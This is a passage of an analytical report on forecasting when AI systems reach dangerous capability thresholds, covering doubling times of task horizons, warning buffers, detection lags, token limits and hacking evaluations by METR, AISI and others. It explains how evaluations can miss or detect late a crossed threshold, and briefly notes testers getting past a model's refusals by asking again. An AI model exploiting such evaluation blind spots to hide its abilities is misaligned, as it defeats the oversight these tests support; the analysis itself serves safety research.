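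Moss's reanalysis of METR's data shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. Of the four curves that fitted about equally well, the one that levelled off almost never reached month-long tasks, while the others reached them in 2027 or 2028. If month-long tasks were the danger threshold, the same measurements would be consistent with both an urgent alert and a false alarm. Acting on a false alarm would waste work on safeguards, but dismissing a real alert would use up the time needed to build them.

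### Tasks with many steps

Part of the steepness on long tasks comes from multiplication. If a task has m steps, and a model gets each one right with probability s independently of the others, it completes the task with probability s^m. On a 32-step task, raising s from 0.90 to 0.98 makes the completion rate leap from 3% to 52%, while the error rate per step falls to a fifth of its former level. That fall takes about 2.3T months if the error rate halves every T months.

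| Success per step | Average steps before the first failure | Completion rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of one completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% | 3,780 |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% | 86 |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% | 14 |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% | 3 |

Ten attempts would be enough to notice the average number of steps rising from four to nine, but they would probably include no completions at either level. Counting steps therefore gives earlier warning than counting completions, and costs much less. On the UK institute's 32-step network, for instance, the best model before Mythos Preview averaged 16 steps but never finished.

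Real steps are not independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of AI agents making production decisions, found that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, which makes the formula overstate completion. Recovery from mistakes has the opposite effect. Ord took the good fit of a constant failure rate as a hint that the agents of the time were poor at recovering. Suppose a model with a per-step success rate of 0.90 learns to notice each failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success. Its per-step rate rises to 0.99 and its completion rate from 3% to 72%, even though it is no better at any step on the first try.

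One hard step in the middle of a task can also mislead testers. If step 20 succeeds 5% of the time and every other step 99% of the time, the model averages about 18 steps and completes 4% of its attempts. A single improvement that lifts step 20 to 90% raises completion to 66%. The model could already do every other step before that improvement, but testers might have concluded from the 18-step average that it had almost half the work still to learn.

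Failures early in a task can completely hide the skills needed later. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on security tasks, used checkpoints to find where each attempt failed. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came before it had gained any information to reuse, which had made it look poor at reusing information from earlier in an attack. A tester can measure later skills separately by starting the model at each stage with the earlier steps already done.

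In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what can be concluded when a model fails every such test. If it fails ten tests at each of a task's four milestones, 40 in all, then at 97.5% confidence its chance of passing all four in one uninterrupted run is below about 0.006%. Forty failures at the complete task would only put that chance below 9%.

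How many attempts that reassurance covers depends on what an attacker loses after a failure. Suppose each attempt is at a single milestone and has a small chance p of passing it. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of finishing within N attempts is about N × p^4. If the attacker keeps all progress, it is about (Np)^4/24, which grows much faster with N. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, if the risk of completion is to stay below 1%, the same 40 failures cover 169 attempts in the first case but only 10 in the second. Both figures assume that the model can't skip a milestone and does no better in a real attack than from the prepared positions. The tests can't confirm either assumption.

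### Jumps over the buffer

In all these cases ability grows smoothly and only the measurements leap. Ability can also rise in true jumps, because developers release models one at a time. Suppose each release multiplies ability by J, and write B for the safety buffer, C*/Ca. On a logarithmic scale the releases are log J apart and the buffer is log B wide. If the releases fall at random relative to the thresholds, and J is larger than B, the chance that no release lands in the buffer is

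1 − log B/log J

With 16-fold jumps between releases and a sixfold buffer, both illustrative, there is a 35% chance that no release lands in the buffer, which leaves no lead time. If the jumps are no larger than the buffer, at least one release always lands in it.

Jumps leave the average lead time unchanged. If releases come every 12 months and each multiplies ability by 16, the average doubling time is three months, and smooth growth through a sixfold buffer would take 7.8 months. With jumps, a release has a 65% chance of landing in the buffer, which gives the developer 12 months until the next release. Otherwise it skips the buffer and gives no lead time, so the average is again 7.8 months. If testing and response take seven months, as in the earlier example, smooth growth leaves just under a month to spare, even with continuous testing. With jumps, the developer has a 65% chance of having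 five months to spare and a 35% chance of being seven months late.

The formula assumes equal jumps, so it can understate the risk from rare large ones. Imagine that nine releases in ten double ability and the tenth multiplies it by 16. The average step is about 2.5-fold, well within a sixfold buffer. But the large jump covers four of every 13 doublings, so there is a 31% chance that the danger threshold lies within it, and an 11% chance overall that a release skips the whole buffer and gives no warning. A developer should therefore size the buffer by the largest jump it considers plausible. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose about 2.4-fold, well within a sixfold buffer, though both measurements were highly uncertain.

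Testing partly trained versions of a model can break a large jump into smaller ones. The developer then gets its warning during the training run, with perhaps weeks to act, and has to be willing to pause the run.

Better elicitation can produce a jump without a new model. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. Measured in odds, that is 5.5 doublings, or 26 months of growth at a doubling time (T) of 4.7 months. If outsiders find such a method after release, the developer can no longer delay the model. Gains from elicitation also multiply gains from training. If a new model is four times as capable as the last under the old methods, and a better method later adds another factor of four, the buffer has to cover a 16-fold jump.

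Barnett and Thiergart add that even without sudden jumps, scores on many benchmarks improve steadily as people find better ways to use the same model. They also worry that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task would look safe in tests, but might learn what it lacks from examples or instructions during a long session.

### Whether precursors come first

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out two conditions for the precursor to come first and give enough warning. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous skill, so that no model can acquire the skill without it, and the gap between the two must be wide enough for testers to catch the precursor in time.

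They argue that developers can't currently justify either assumption. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will arise before others, and an AI system may find ways of causing harm that don't require the skills humans would use. Nobody can predict the size of the gap either, and a small increase in scale might take a model from having few of the precursors to having all of them. Repeated experience could build confidence in such predictions, but there may be few generations of models before the dangerous one. They therefore want regulators to halt development when a company can't justify its assumptions.

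Their case is strongest when the precursor is merely associated with the danger. When the precursor is a required part of the dangerous task, a model can't gain the dangerous skill before the precursor, at least within a single test setting. For example, a model can't complete a 32-step attack more often than it completes the hardest step, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses this fact to set a limit on risk. The guarantee fails if there is a way around the step. It also doesn't establish how large the gap between precursor and danger will be, and as the example of the retried steps shows, one improvement can close most of that gap.

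Models also master tasks in a somewhat predictable order. Barnett and Thiergart concede that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's software tasks, human completion time predicts difficulty for AI well outside the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, so models generally master longer tasks later. But they cite studies that found a weak relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An alert based on task length is therefore more reliable for software and hacking than for, say, persuasion or biology.

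The disagreement is partly about what precursor tests are for. Barnett and Thiergart object to treating the absence of precursors as proof that further development is safe, and the software data don't refute that objection. They still think developers should run the tests. A precursor that usually comes first is worth watching for if the developer has a plan in case it doesn't.

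## Simulations of how late tests detect a crossed threshold

A precursor is useful only if the tests detect it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) treat detection as a matter of chance and calculate how far an AI system gets past a threshold before a test detects this. In a later paper, Bova examines what happens when testers can't afford their hardest tests.

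### The chance of missing a crossing

Bova and colleagues place every test on a single scale of severity, y. A test at 7 checks for a more dangerous skill than a test at 5. The system's true position on the scale at time t is y_t. Tests above y_t never detect anything, and tests below it can miss the skill they check for. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest severity at which any test detects a skill, so it is a lower bound on y_t.

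The quality of the tests enters through r(y), the detection rate at each severity. In a thin slice of the scale, of width du, the chance of a detection is r(u)du and the chance of none is 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying the second figure over every slice between ŷ and y_t gives

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t

F is the probability that the estimate is no higher than ŷ, which happens when the tests detect nothing between ŷ and the system's true level. The integral adds up the testing in that range, and more testing makes it less likely that all of it failed to detect anything.

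If the detection rate r is constant, the chance that tests have not yet detected a crossing of the threshold y* is exp(−r(y_t − y*)). When the system is one unit past the threshold, that chance is 14% if r is 2 and 61% if r is 0.5.

The paper's examples use a scale from 0 to 10, with danger rising by one unit per time step and the threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivity rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results.

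| Testing | Average lag, sensitive tests | Average lag, weak tests | Crossing missed, sensitive tests | Crossing missed, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even across the scale | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps | almost never | just under 10% |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above severity 6 | just under 0.5 | 1.27 | about 10% | 40% |
| Same, with the threshold also above 6 | about 1 | about 1 | over 80% | over 80% |

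Even the weak tests do fairly well in the first row, because they cover every severity and more of them apply at each step. In the second row, there is only one unit of decent testing after the threshold in which to detect the crossing. The weak tests' average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average covers only the crossings that the tests eventually detect, and many of the first row's late detections have become misses. In the third row, sensitivity below the threshold makes no difference, since only tests above it can show a crossing.

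### Where to aim the tests

Bova and colleagues draw two failure modes from these examples. First, testers who concentrate on skills below the threshold and neglect those just above it can detect the crossing long after it happens, or miss it completely. Second, the gap between true and estimated danger can widen quickly once a system outgrows the well-tested range. With even testing, the gap settles at 1/r, or half a unit for the sensitive tests. If the rate falls to 0.1 above severity 6, the formula gives an average estimate that rises only from 5.5 to 6.4 while the true danger rises from 6 to 10, so progress would appear to have nearly stopped.

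Swapping the rates in the paper's examples, so that testing is thin up to severity 6 and heavy beyond it, increases the average lag by about one step. Testers also see almost nothing of the rise towards the threshold. If they have set the threshold too high, harm can occur below it without any warning, and funders may take a long run of empty results to mean that the danger is far away.

Testing only near the current frontier fails more gradually. Testers use their estimate of present danger to choose the next tests. That estimate is already too low, so each round starts further behind. A sudden rise in danger makes this worse, because the past trend gives testers no reason to test for more severe dangers. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They don't say how much should go to each, and the right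 split depends on how well testers can forecast growth.

They also simulate a developer that funds tests generously at first, then cuts the funding under competitive pressure. The estimate starts out accurate and even improves, because the early money bought tests for dangers still to come. Then systems become too capable for those tests, sensitivity drops sharply just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very small. Accurate past estimates are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be right, unless spending on harder tests has kept up.

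### From lateness to warning

All these lags are measured from when the system crosses the danger threshold, so even the best result, half a step, is a late detection. The examples include no alert threshold or response time, but the formula also applies when the system crosses the alert threshold, Ca. The lag is then subtracted from the lead time.

Suppose that one unit of severity is one doubling of capability. With n doublings between Ca and C*, and with E months of testing and R months of response, the detection has to come within n − (E + R)/T doublings of the alert. The chance that it comes too late is

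exp(−r × (n − (E + R)/T))

The next table applies this to the example developer from earlier, who has a four-doubling buffer and needs seven months to test and respond. The figures are for continuous testing, so any wait between rounds would make all of them worse.

| T (months) | Doublings left for detection | Too late, r = 2 | Too late, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.2% | 21% |
| 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.7% | 28% |
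| 2 | 0.5 | 37% | 78% |

Sensitive tests almost remove the risk of late detection at the two slower rates of growth. When T is two months, the risk stays above one in three even with sensitive tests, because testing and response take up nearly the whole buffer.

### What a smaller budget does

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) replaces the abstract scale with task length and adds costs. It simulates a new AI system every three months from 2025 to 2030, with time horizons that follow METR's original trend of doubling every seven months. Each system's success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve. All the simulated curves have the same slope, the average of METR's fitted slopes, although those varied considerably between systems.

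The costs also come from METR's data, in which doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of running an AI system on it. Bova defines a full evaluation as one whose tasks range from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Testers with less money drop the longest tasks first.

Because cost is proportional to length, the longest tasks take most of the budget. If β, the slope of the success curve, is 1, a full evaluation runs from one ninth of the system's true horizon, h, to nine times h. With a share g of the full budget, the longest affordable task is

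h × (9g + (1 − g)/9)

Halving the budget removes only about the top doubling of difficulty and 15% of the tasks. A tenth of the budget still covers half of the tasks, those up to exactly h.

Bova then compared two ways of turning the results into an alarm. One was METR's logistic method, which gives a 50% horizon. The other imitated ordinary benchmark scoring by adding up the success rates at each level of difficulty, with harder levels counting for more. Bova set both alarms to go off at a horizon of 2^20 seconds, about 12 days. Bova calls this roughly two weeks, which is right in calendar time, but it is more than seven 40-hour work weeks.

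The logistic method detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing later and, in a growing share of runs, missed it.

The difference comes from how each method treats a task that nobody ran. The weighted score gives it zero, the same as a failed task. The logistic fit leaves it out and estimates the horizon from the remaining tasks, whose lengths are known. With a tenth of the budget, those tasks still cover success rates from 90% down to 50%, which is enough to locate the 50% point.

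Bova's formulas allow a rough calculation of the delay. The figures below set β at 1 and ignore random variation between runs.

| Share of full budget | Success rate on the longest task | Delay of the weighted score (doublings) | Delay at T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 18% | 1.0 | 7 months |
| 25% | 30% | 2.8 | 20 months |
| 10% | 50% | 7.7 | 54 months |

This also explains why some alarms never came. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a system reaches 2^20 seconds in about September 2029, and an alarm delayed by 20 months would come after the simulation ends.

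The simulation holds the budget at a fixed share of the cost of a full evaluation, but that cost doubles whenever the horizon does. Unless running costs fall, a developer whose fixed budget covers a full evaluation today can pay for half of one after one doubling time and a tenth after 3.3. With T at 4.7 months, 3.3 doubling times is less than 16 months. Bova counts only the cost of running the AI system, and names staff budgets and research time as costs to add. These may matter more at present, since a run through Zero Energy can cost little in computing, but somebody had to design and build the network first.

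### How well the assumptions hold

The simulation favors the logistic method because it generates results from the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real data fit a logistic curve less neatly, and when METR tried a range of reasonable methods on Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates of its 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5. Giving every system the same slope is easier to defend, because Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

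The method also needs tasks near the system's horizon. If β is 1, a system at Bova's threshold would complete even a 30-hour task, the limit of METR's older suite, about 91% of the time, so almost nothing in the suite would be hard enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%. Bova's budget cuts are milder because they shorten the tests in proportion to the system's ability, whereas the tasks in a fixed suite become easier relative to the system with every release.

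Bova also treats task lengths as exact. In March 2026, METR published a simulation of how errors in those lengths affect horizon estimates. METR added extra random error to the lengths, refitted the horizons on 200 altered data sets at each level of error, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the result with no error. For leading systems, the corrected 50% horizon was about 30% lower, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. An overestimate of that size would trigger an alert about half a doubling too soon. This would add to the warning, but it would also mean acting on a system that had not yet reached the alert threshold.

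Bova and colleagues assume there are no false alarms, though they acknowledge that real tests can produce them. Their estimate is especially vulnerable to this error because it takes the highest result from any test. Suppose there are 50 independent tests above a system's true level, and each has a 1% chance of a false detection, perhaps because the answer was in the training data. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 39%. Adding more tests shortens the lag but makes a false alarm more likely. The paper also lists motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, since a developer with a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false alarm, which is easier to do if false alarms are common.

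The choice of tasks can determine whether an alarm is raised. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours with the public tasks included and 7 hours 11 minutes without them. An alert threshold of ten hours would have been reached only with the public tasks included. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the high scores on them probably legitimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured both false alarms and delays for a related problem, detecting that progress has sped up. It simulated AI models and benchmarks, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date, and checked how soon a fitted line showed the change. Detection took two to three months with moderate noise. Increasing the noise eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times it, made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the speed-up hardly affected the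 delay. When progress had not sped up, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In real data, it found that the rate of progress rose 1.95-fold in April 2024, just short of the twofold change needed to count as a detection.

The speed of detection also depends on the amount of data. One example set-up has 600 models over ten years, or about five a month, while a developer tracking its own releases has far fewer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a rule for a single company's models that triggers when capability improves at five times its baseline rate, measured between releases at least three months apart. If releases come more often than that, comparing each model with its predecessor can never trigger the rule, so the paper suggests comparing it with an earlier model. The minimum gap should reduce false alarms from releases close together, but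 three months is longer than a doubling when T is two months.

Measuring danger on a single scale is another simplification. Bova and colleagues note that the greatest risks come from systems that combine several dangerous skills, such as long-term planning and deception. Such a system could be dangerous while scoring moderately on each test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses a single number for capability and reports that it predicts most benchmark scores well. But it cites an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in the data, common in Claude models, of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. A general score would understate the hacking ability of a system with that profile, so a developer worried about hacking needs a separate scale for it.

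Neither study models poor elicitation, which lowers all test results together. In the first paper's example, testers with sensitive tests who bring out one unit less than a system's true ability would detect the crossing 1.5 steps late on average instead of 0.5, as late as testers whose tests are a quarter as sensitive. The logistic method doesn't correct this error, since it is fitted to the lowered results. Bova proposes measuring how the error shrinks as testers spend more time on research, which would show whether a limited budget is better spent on elicitation or on longer tasks. Bova and colleagues did not estimate r, the detection rate in the 2024 model, for any real set of tests.

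The seven-month doubling time is also out of date. METR's later estimate of 131 days, for models since 2023, moves the crossing of 2^20 seconds from September 2029 to about February 2028. Its estimate of 89 days, for models since 2024, moves the crossing to spring 2027. At the 89-day rate, each three-month step in the simulation covers a full doubling instead of less than half of one. Budget cuts cause the same delay in doublings at any growth rate. A weighted score on half the budget uses up one doubling of a four-doubling buffer. The remaining three doublings last 14 months when the doubling time T is 4.7 months, but only six when T is 2 months, and the illustrative developer needs seven months to test and respond.

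## Measured doubling times and the limits of the tests

Estimates of T come mainly from METR, which measures software tasks, and from AISI and the research firm Lyptus Research, which measure hacking. The estimates range from under three months to almost ten, mostly because they cover different years and tasks.

### The estimates so far

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days on the new suite, down from 165 on the original. For the whole period since 2019 the estimate stayed at 196 days, though the three oldest models kept their old scores.

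The two estimates cover mostly the same models, so this drop doesn't mean that progress sped up in January. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower and GPT-5's was 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Changing the tasks can therefore change T by a fifth even when the set of models hardly changes.

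AISI uses a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each attempt may use up to 2.5 million tokens, and the headline figure is the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, broke this trend.

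Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024.

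The table's last column applies each estimate to the earlier example, which has 13 months of delay and four doublings between the alert and the danger.

| Suite | Period | T (months) | Usable warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, original suite | 2019–2025 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| METR, software, original suite | since 2023 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| METR, software, January 2026 suite | since 2023 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
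| METR, software, January 2026 suite | since 2024 | 2.9 | −1.4 |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | not stated | 8 | 19 |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 estimate | since late 2024 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | since 2019 | 9.8 | 26.2 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | since 2024 | 5.7 | 9.8 |

Within each suite, the later starting year gives the faster growth. The estimates that start in 2024 lie between 2.9 and 5.7 months.

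The newest figure falls inside that range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It adds that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the example has 1.4 months of usable warning.

Software and hacking skills seem to be growing at similar speeds. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included, which is close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because METR's suite contains some hacking tasks and both groups test many of the same models.

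### When the estimate changes after the alert

AISI's estimate of T fell from 8 months to 4.7 within a single quarter. Suppose a model had crossed the alert threshold in November 2025, four doublings below the dangerous level. The developer would have expected models to reach that level in 32 months, in mid-2028. In February, the new estimate would have moved the date to mid-2027. After three months, the time remaining would have fallen from 32 months to about 16. If growth had sped up only in February, 17 months would have remained.

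A developer that began building safeguards as soon as the first results arrived would still finish in time, but one that used the forecast to schedule the work might not. If the safeguards take six months and the developer aims to finish one month before the forecast date, it starts in month 25. At a T of 4.7 months, the danger arrives in month 18.8. The revised estimate would have to come by month 12.8 to leave six months for the work.

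A warning stated in doublings holds up better than one stated as a date. "Four doublings away" was as true in February as in November, apart from any growth in between. The developer can recalculate the date whenever a new estimate of T comes out.

Measurements of past models also change. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes in August 2025, and the January 2026 suite raised the estimate to 214 minutes. If the alert threshold had been three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it at release, and the revision almost six months later would have put it above. ErnestScribbler found another possible correction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would then have reached any fixed threshold about two months earlier than the published figures imply.

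Models can also change between releases. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview after its first tests, and the later version did better. A result can therefore go out of date before the company announces anything new.

### Where the tests run out

The longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Few of the human times for these six tasks were measured.

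METR's suite has more long tasks but a similar problem with timings. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks across the whole suite have no valid human timing. Adding long tasks lowered the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but METR still called its intervals very wide.

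A perfect score gives a lower limit on a model's horizon but no upper limit. The next table shows how little it narrows the range of possible horizons. The table assumes that the six longest tasks each take ten hours, that a model attempts each once, and that METR's success curve applies with a slope, β, of 1.

| True 50% horizon | Success rate on a ten-hour task | Chance of six successes out of six |
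|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% | 2% |
| 20 hours | 67% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 80 hours | 89% | 49% |
| 160 hours | 94% | 70% |
| 320 hours | 97% | 83% |

Six successes would be unsurprising for a model with a horizon of 40 hours or one of 320 hours. Those horizons are three doublings apart, or 14 months of growth at a doubling time (T) of 4.7 months. Adding attempts improves the precision only slowly. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10-hour horizon from a 20-hour one at the 5% significance level, testers need about 130 independent attempts by each model. To distinguish 160 hours from 320, they need about 820.

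The ceiling tends to fall near the dangerous level because testers build tasks that are practical to run and time, while the attacks that cause serious harm are long. In the example, a suite that ends at 12 hours covers about three and a half of the four doublings between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, but only a handful of its tasks give any information about the last doubling. The developer's measurements of growth are therefore good while there is plenty of time but become poor in the final months.

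AISI has already had this problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, when it could not tell whether they were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. In the example, a fall in T from 4.7 months to 2 would make the safeguards late instead of early. A developer that ignored the ceiling could make a worse mistake, because scores near 100% look like a skill that is levelling off, and a plot of them would suggest that the danger was receding.

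Testers can build harder tasks, but recent suites have not lasted long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged January suite as "nearly saturated". At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite needs tasks ten times as long to last another year. If METR wanted 30 new tasks and had four people attempt each, about its usual number, the timing alone would take roughly one person's working year (1,920 hours) at 16 hours per task, and ten working years at 160 hours per task.

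Simulated networks avoid some of this cost, since testers can count an attack as a success or a failure without timing anyone. But a model can reach the top score on these tests too. AISI expected the Zero Energy network to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At 95% confidence, the model's true success rate on this network is above 78%. This result doesn't show how much harder a network the model could take over, and testers can't calculate a doubling time from a single network.

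### What the token limit hides

AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. The limit lowers every score enough to keep the newest models measurable and comparable with older ones. AISI acknowledges that the limit and the simple software it uses to run the models both lead it to underestimate what they can do.

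An attacker has no reason to stop at the tests' limit of 2.5 million tokens. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that rate, an attempt that uses all 2.5 million tokens costs roughly $2.

When Lyptus Research raised the token budget from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain of 1.8 doublings equals ten months of growth at the firm's estimated doubling time of 5.7 months. The test with the smaller budget would not have triggered an alert set at five hours, although the model's horizon with the larger budget was more than double that threshold.

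AISI finds that recent models gain more from larger token budgets than older ones do, so the limit makes growth look slower than it is. If extra tokens helped every model by the same factor, the limit would only delay the alert, without affecting T. Suppose a model from a year ago gained nothing from the larger budget and a current model gains 1.8 doublings. With the small budget, growth is one doubling every 5.7 months, or 2.1 doublings over the year. With the large budget, it is 3.9 doublings, so T is 3.1 months. Lyptus Research also concluded that it was probably underestimating the rate of progress.

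A developer could test each model at two budgets, using the small one to keep the trend comparable over time and the large one to better judge whether the model has reached the alert threshold. Models can start completing every task at the large budget long before they do at the small one. This matters less for an alert than for a trend, because a model that completes every task has clearly passed any threshold within the suite.

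### From closed models to downloadable ones

Lead time ends when some model reaches the danger threshold. If that model is closed, people can use it only through its developer's service, so the developer can still monitor users, block requests and withdraw access. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone. Once it is released, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Society therefore has a second period to prepare, between a closed model acquiring a skill and an open-weight model matching it.

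AISI estimated this interval by matching each new open-weight model to an older closed model that performed about as well. On 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated networks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few networks.

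Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag in hacking at 5.7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven in October 2026. Epoch AI found that the lag on its index of general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. Defenders who relied on that general figure could therefore expect open-weight models to catch up in hacking sooner than they do.

Dividing the lag by T converts it into doublings.

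| Estimate of the lag | Months | Doublings at T = 8 | Doublings at T = 4.7 | Doublings at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from 2025 | 6–10 | 0.8–1.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 3–5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9–1.5 | 2–3.5 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 | 0.8–0.9 | 1.3–1.5 | 3–3.5 |

A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are catching up in ability. At the doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, the earlier lag was 0.8 to 1.3 doublings. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the July lag is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings. On these figures, the gap in ability stayed about the same, and open-weight models took fewer months to cover it. But AISI's later estimate applies the 4.7-month doubling time to all growth since late 2024. On that estimate, the earlier lag was 1.3 to 2.1 doublings, so the gap narrowed.

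The months matter more to defenders, because installing security updates takes as long as it did before. If an organisation needs, for illustration, six months to strengthen its systems after a closed model shows a new skill, AISI's range means it would finish between one month early and two months late. Defenders also lose any time between the closed model's creation and their learning what it can do.

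The true lag may be shorter than measured. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The models' safeguards were only a small obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

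However, researchers can calculate these lags only after an open-weight model has matched a closed one. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the large jump of April 2026, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. They could take more or less than seven months to match Mythos Preview.

### Do time horizons track real danger?

Some of the evidence that the measured doubling times reflect real growth in ability is that separate measurements agree. Three groups using different tasks found doubling times of a few months, and the two models that broke AISI's trend on short hacking tasks also did better than any other model at the time on its simulated networks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' overall ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling they got almost the same curve as METR, so the growth is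 unlikely to be an artefact of how METR timed people. There is also evidence from real software. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 each.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges horizons derived from benchmarks by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI in ordinary work. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that slower growth applied to dangerous skills, both T and the warning would be longer than the tests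 suggest.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR had already found that the models it tested perform substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole than when an automatic check grades it.

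Naam's factor of 33 needs some care, however, because the benchmark figure is converted from Epoch AI's general index, not measured directly by METR. The internal tasks may also include some that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were like that, an 80% success rate overall would require 94% on the rest, and with β at 1, that alone would make the 80% horizon four times shorter. This would account for two of the five doublings in Naam's gap without any difference in the models' ability.

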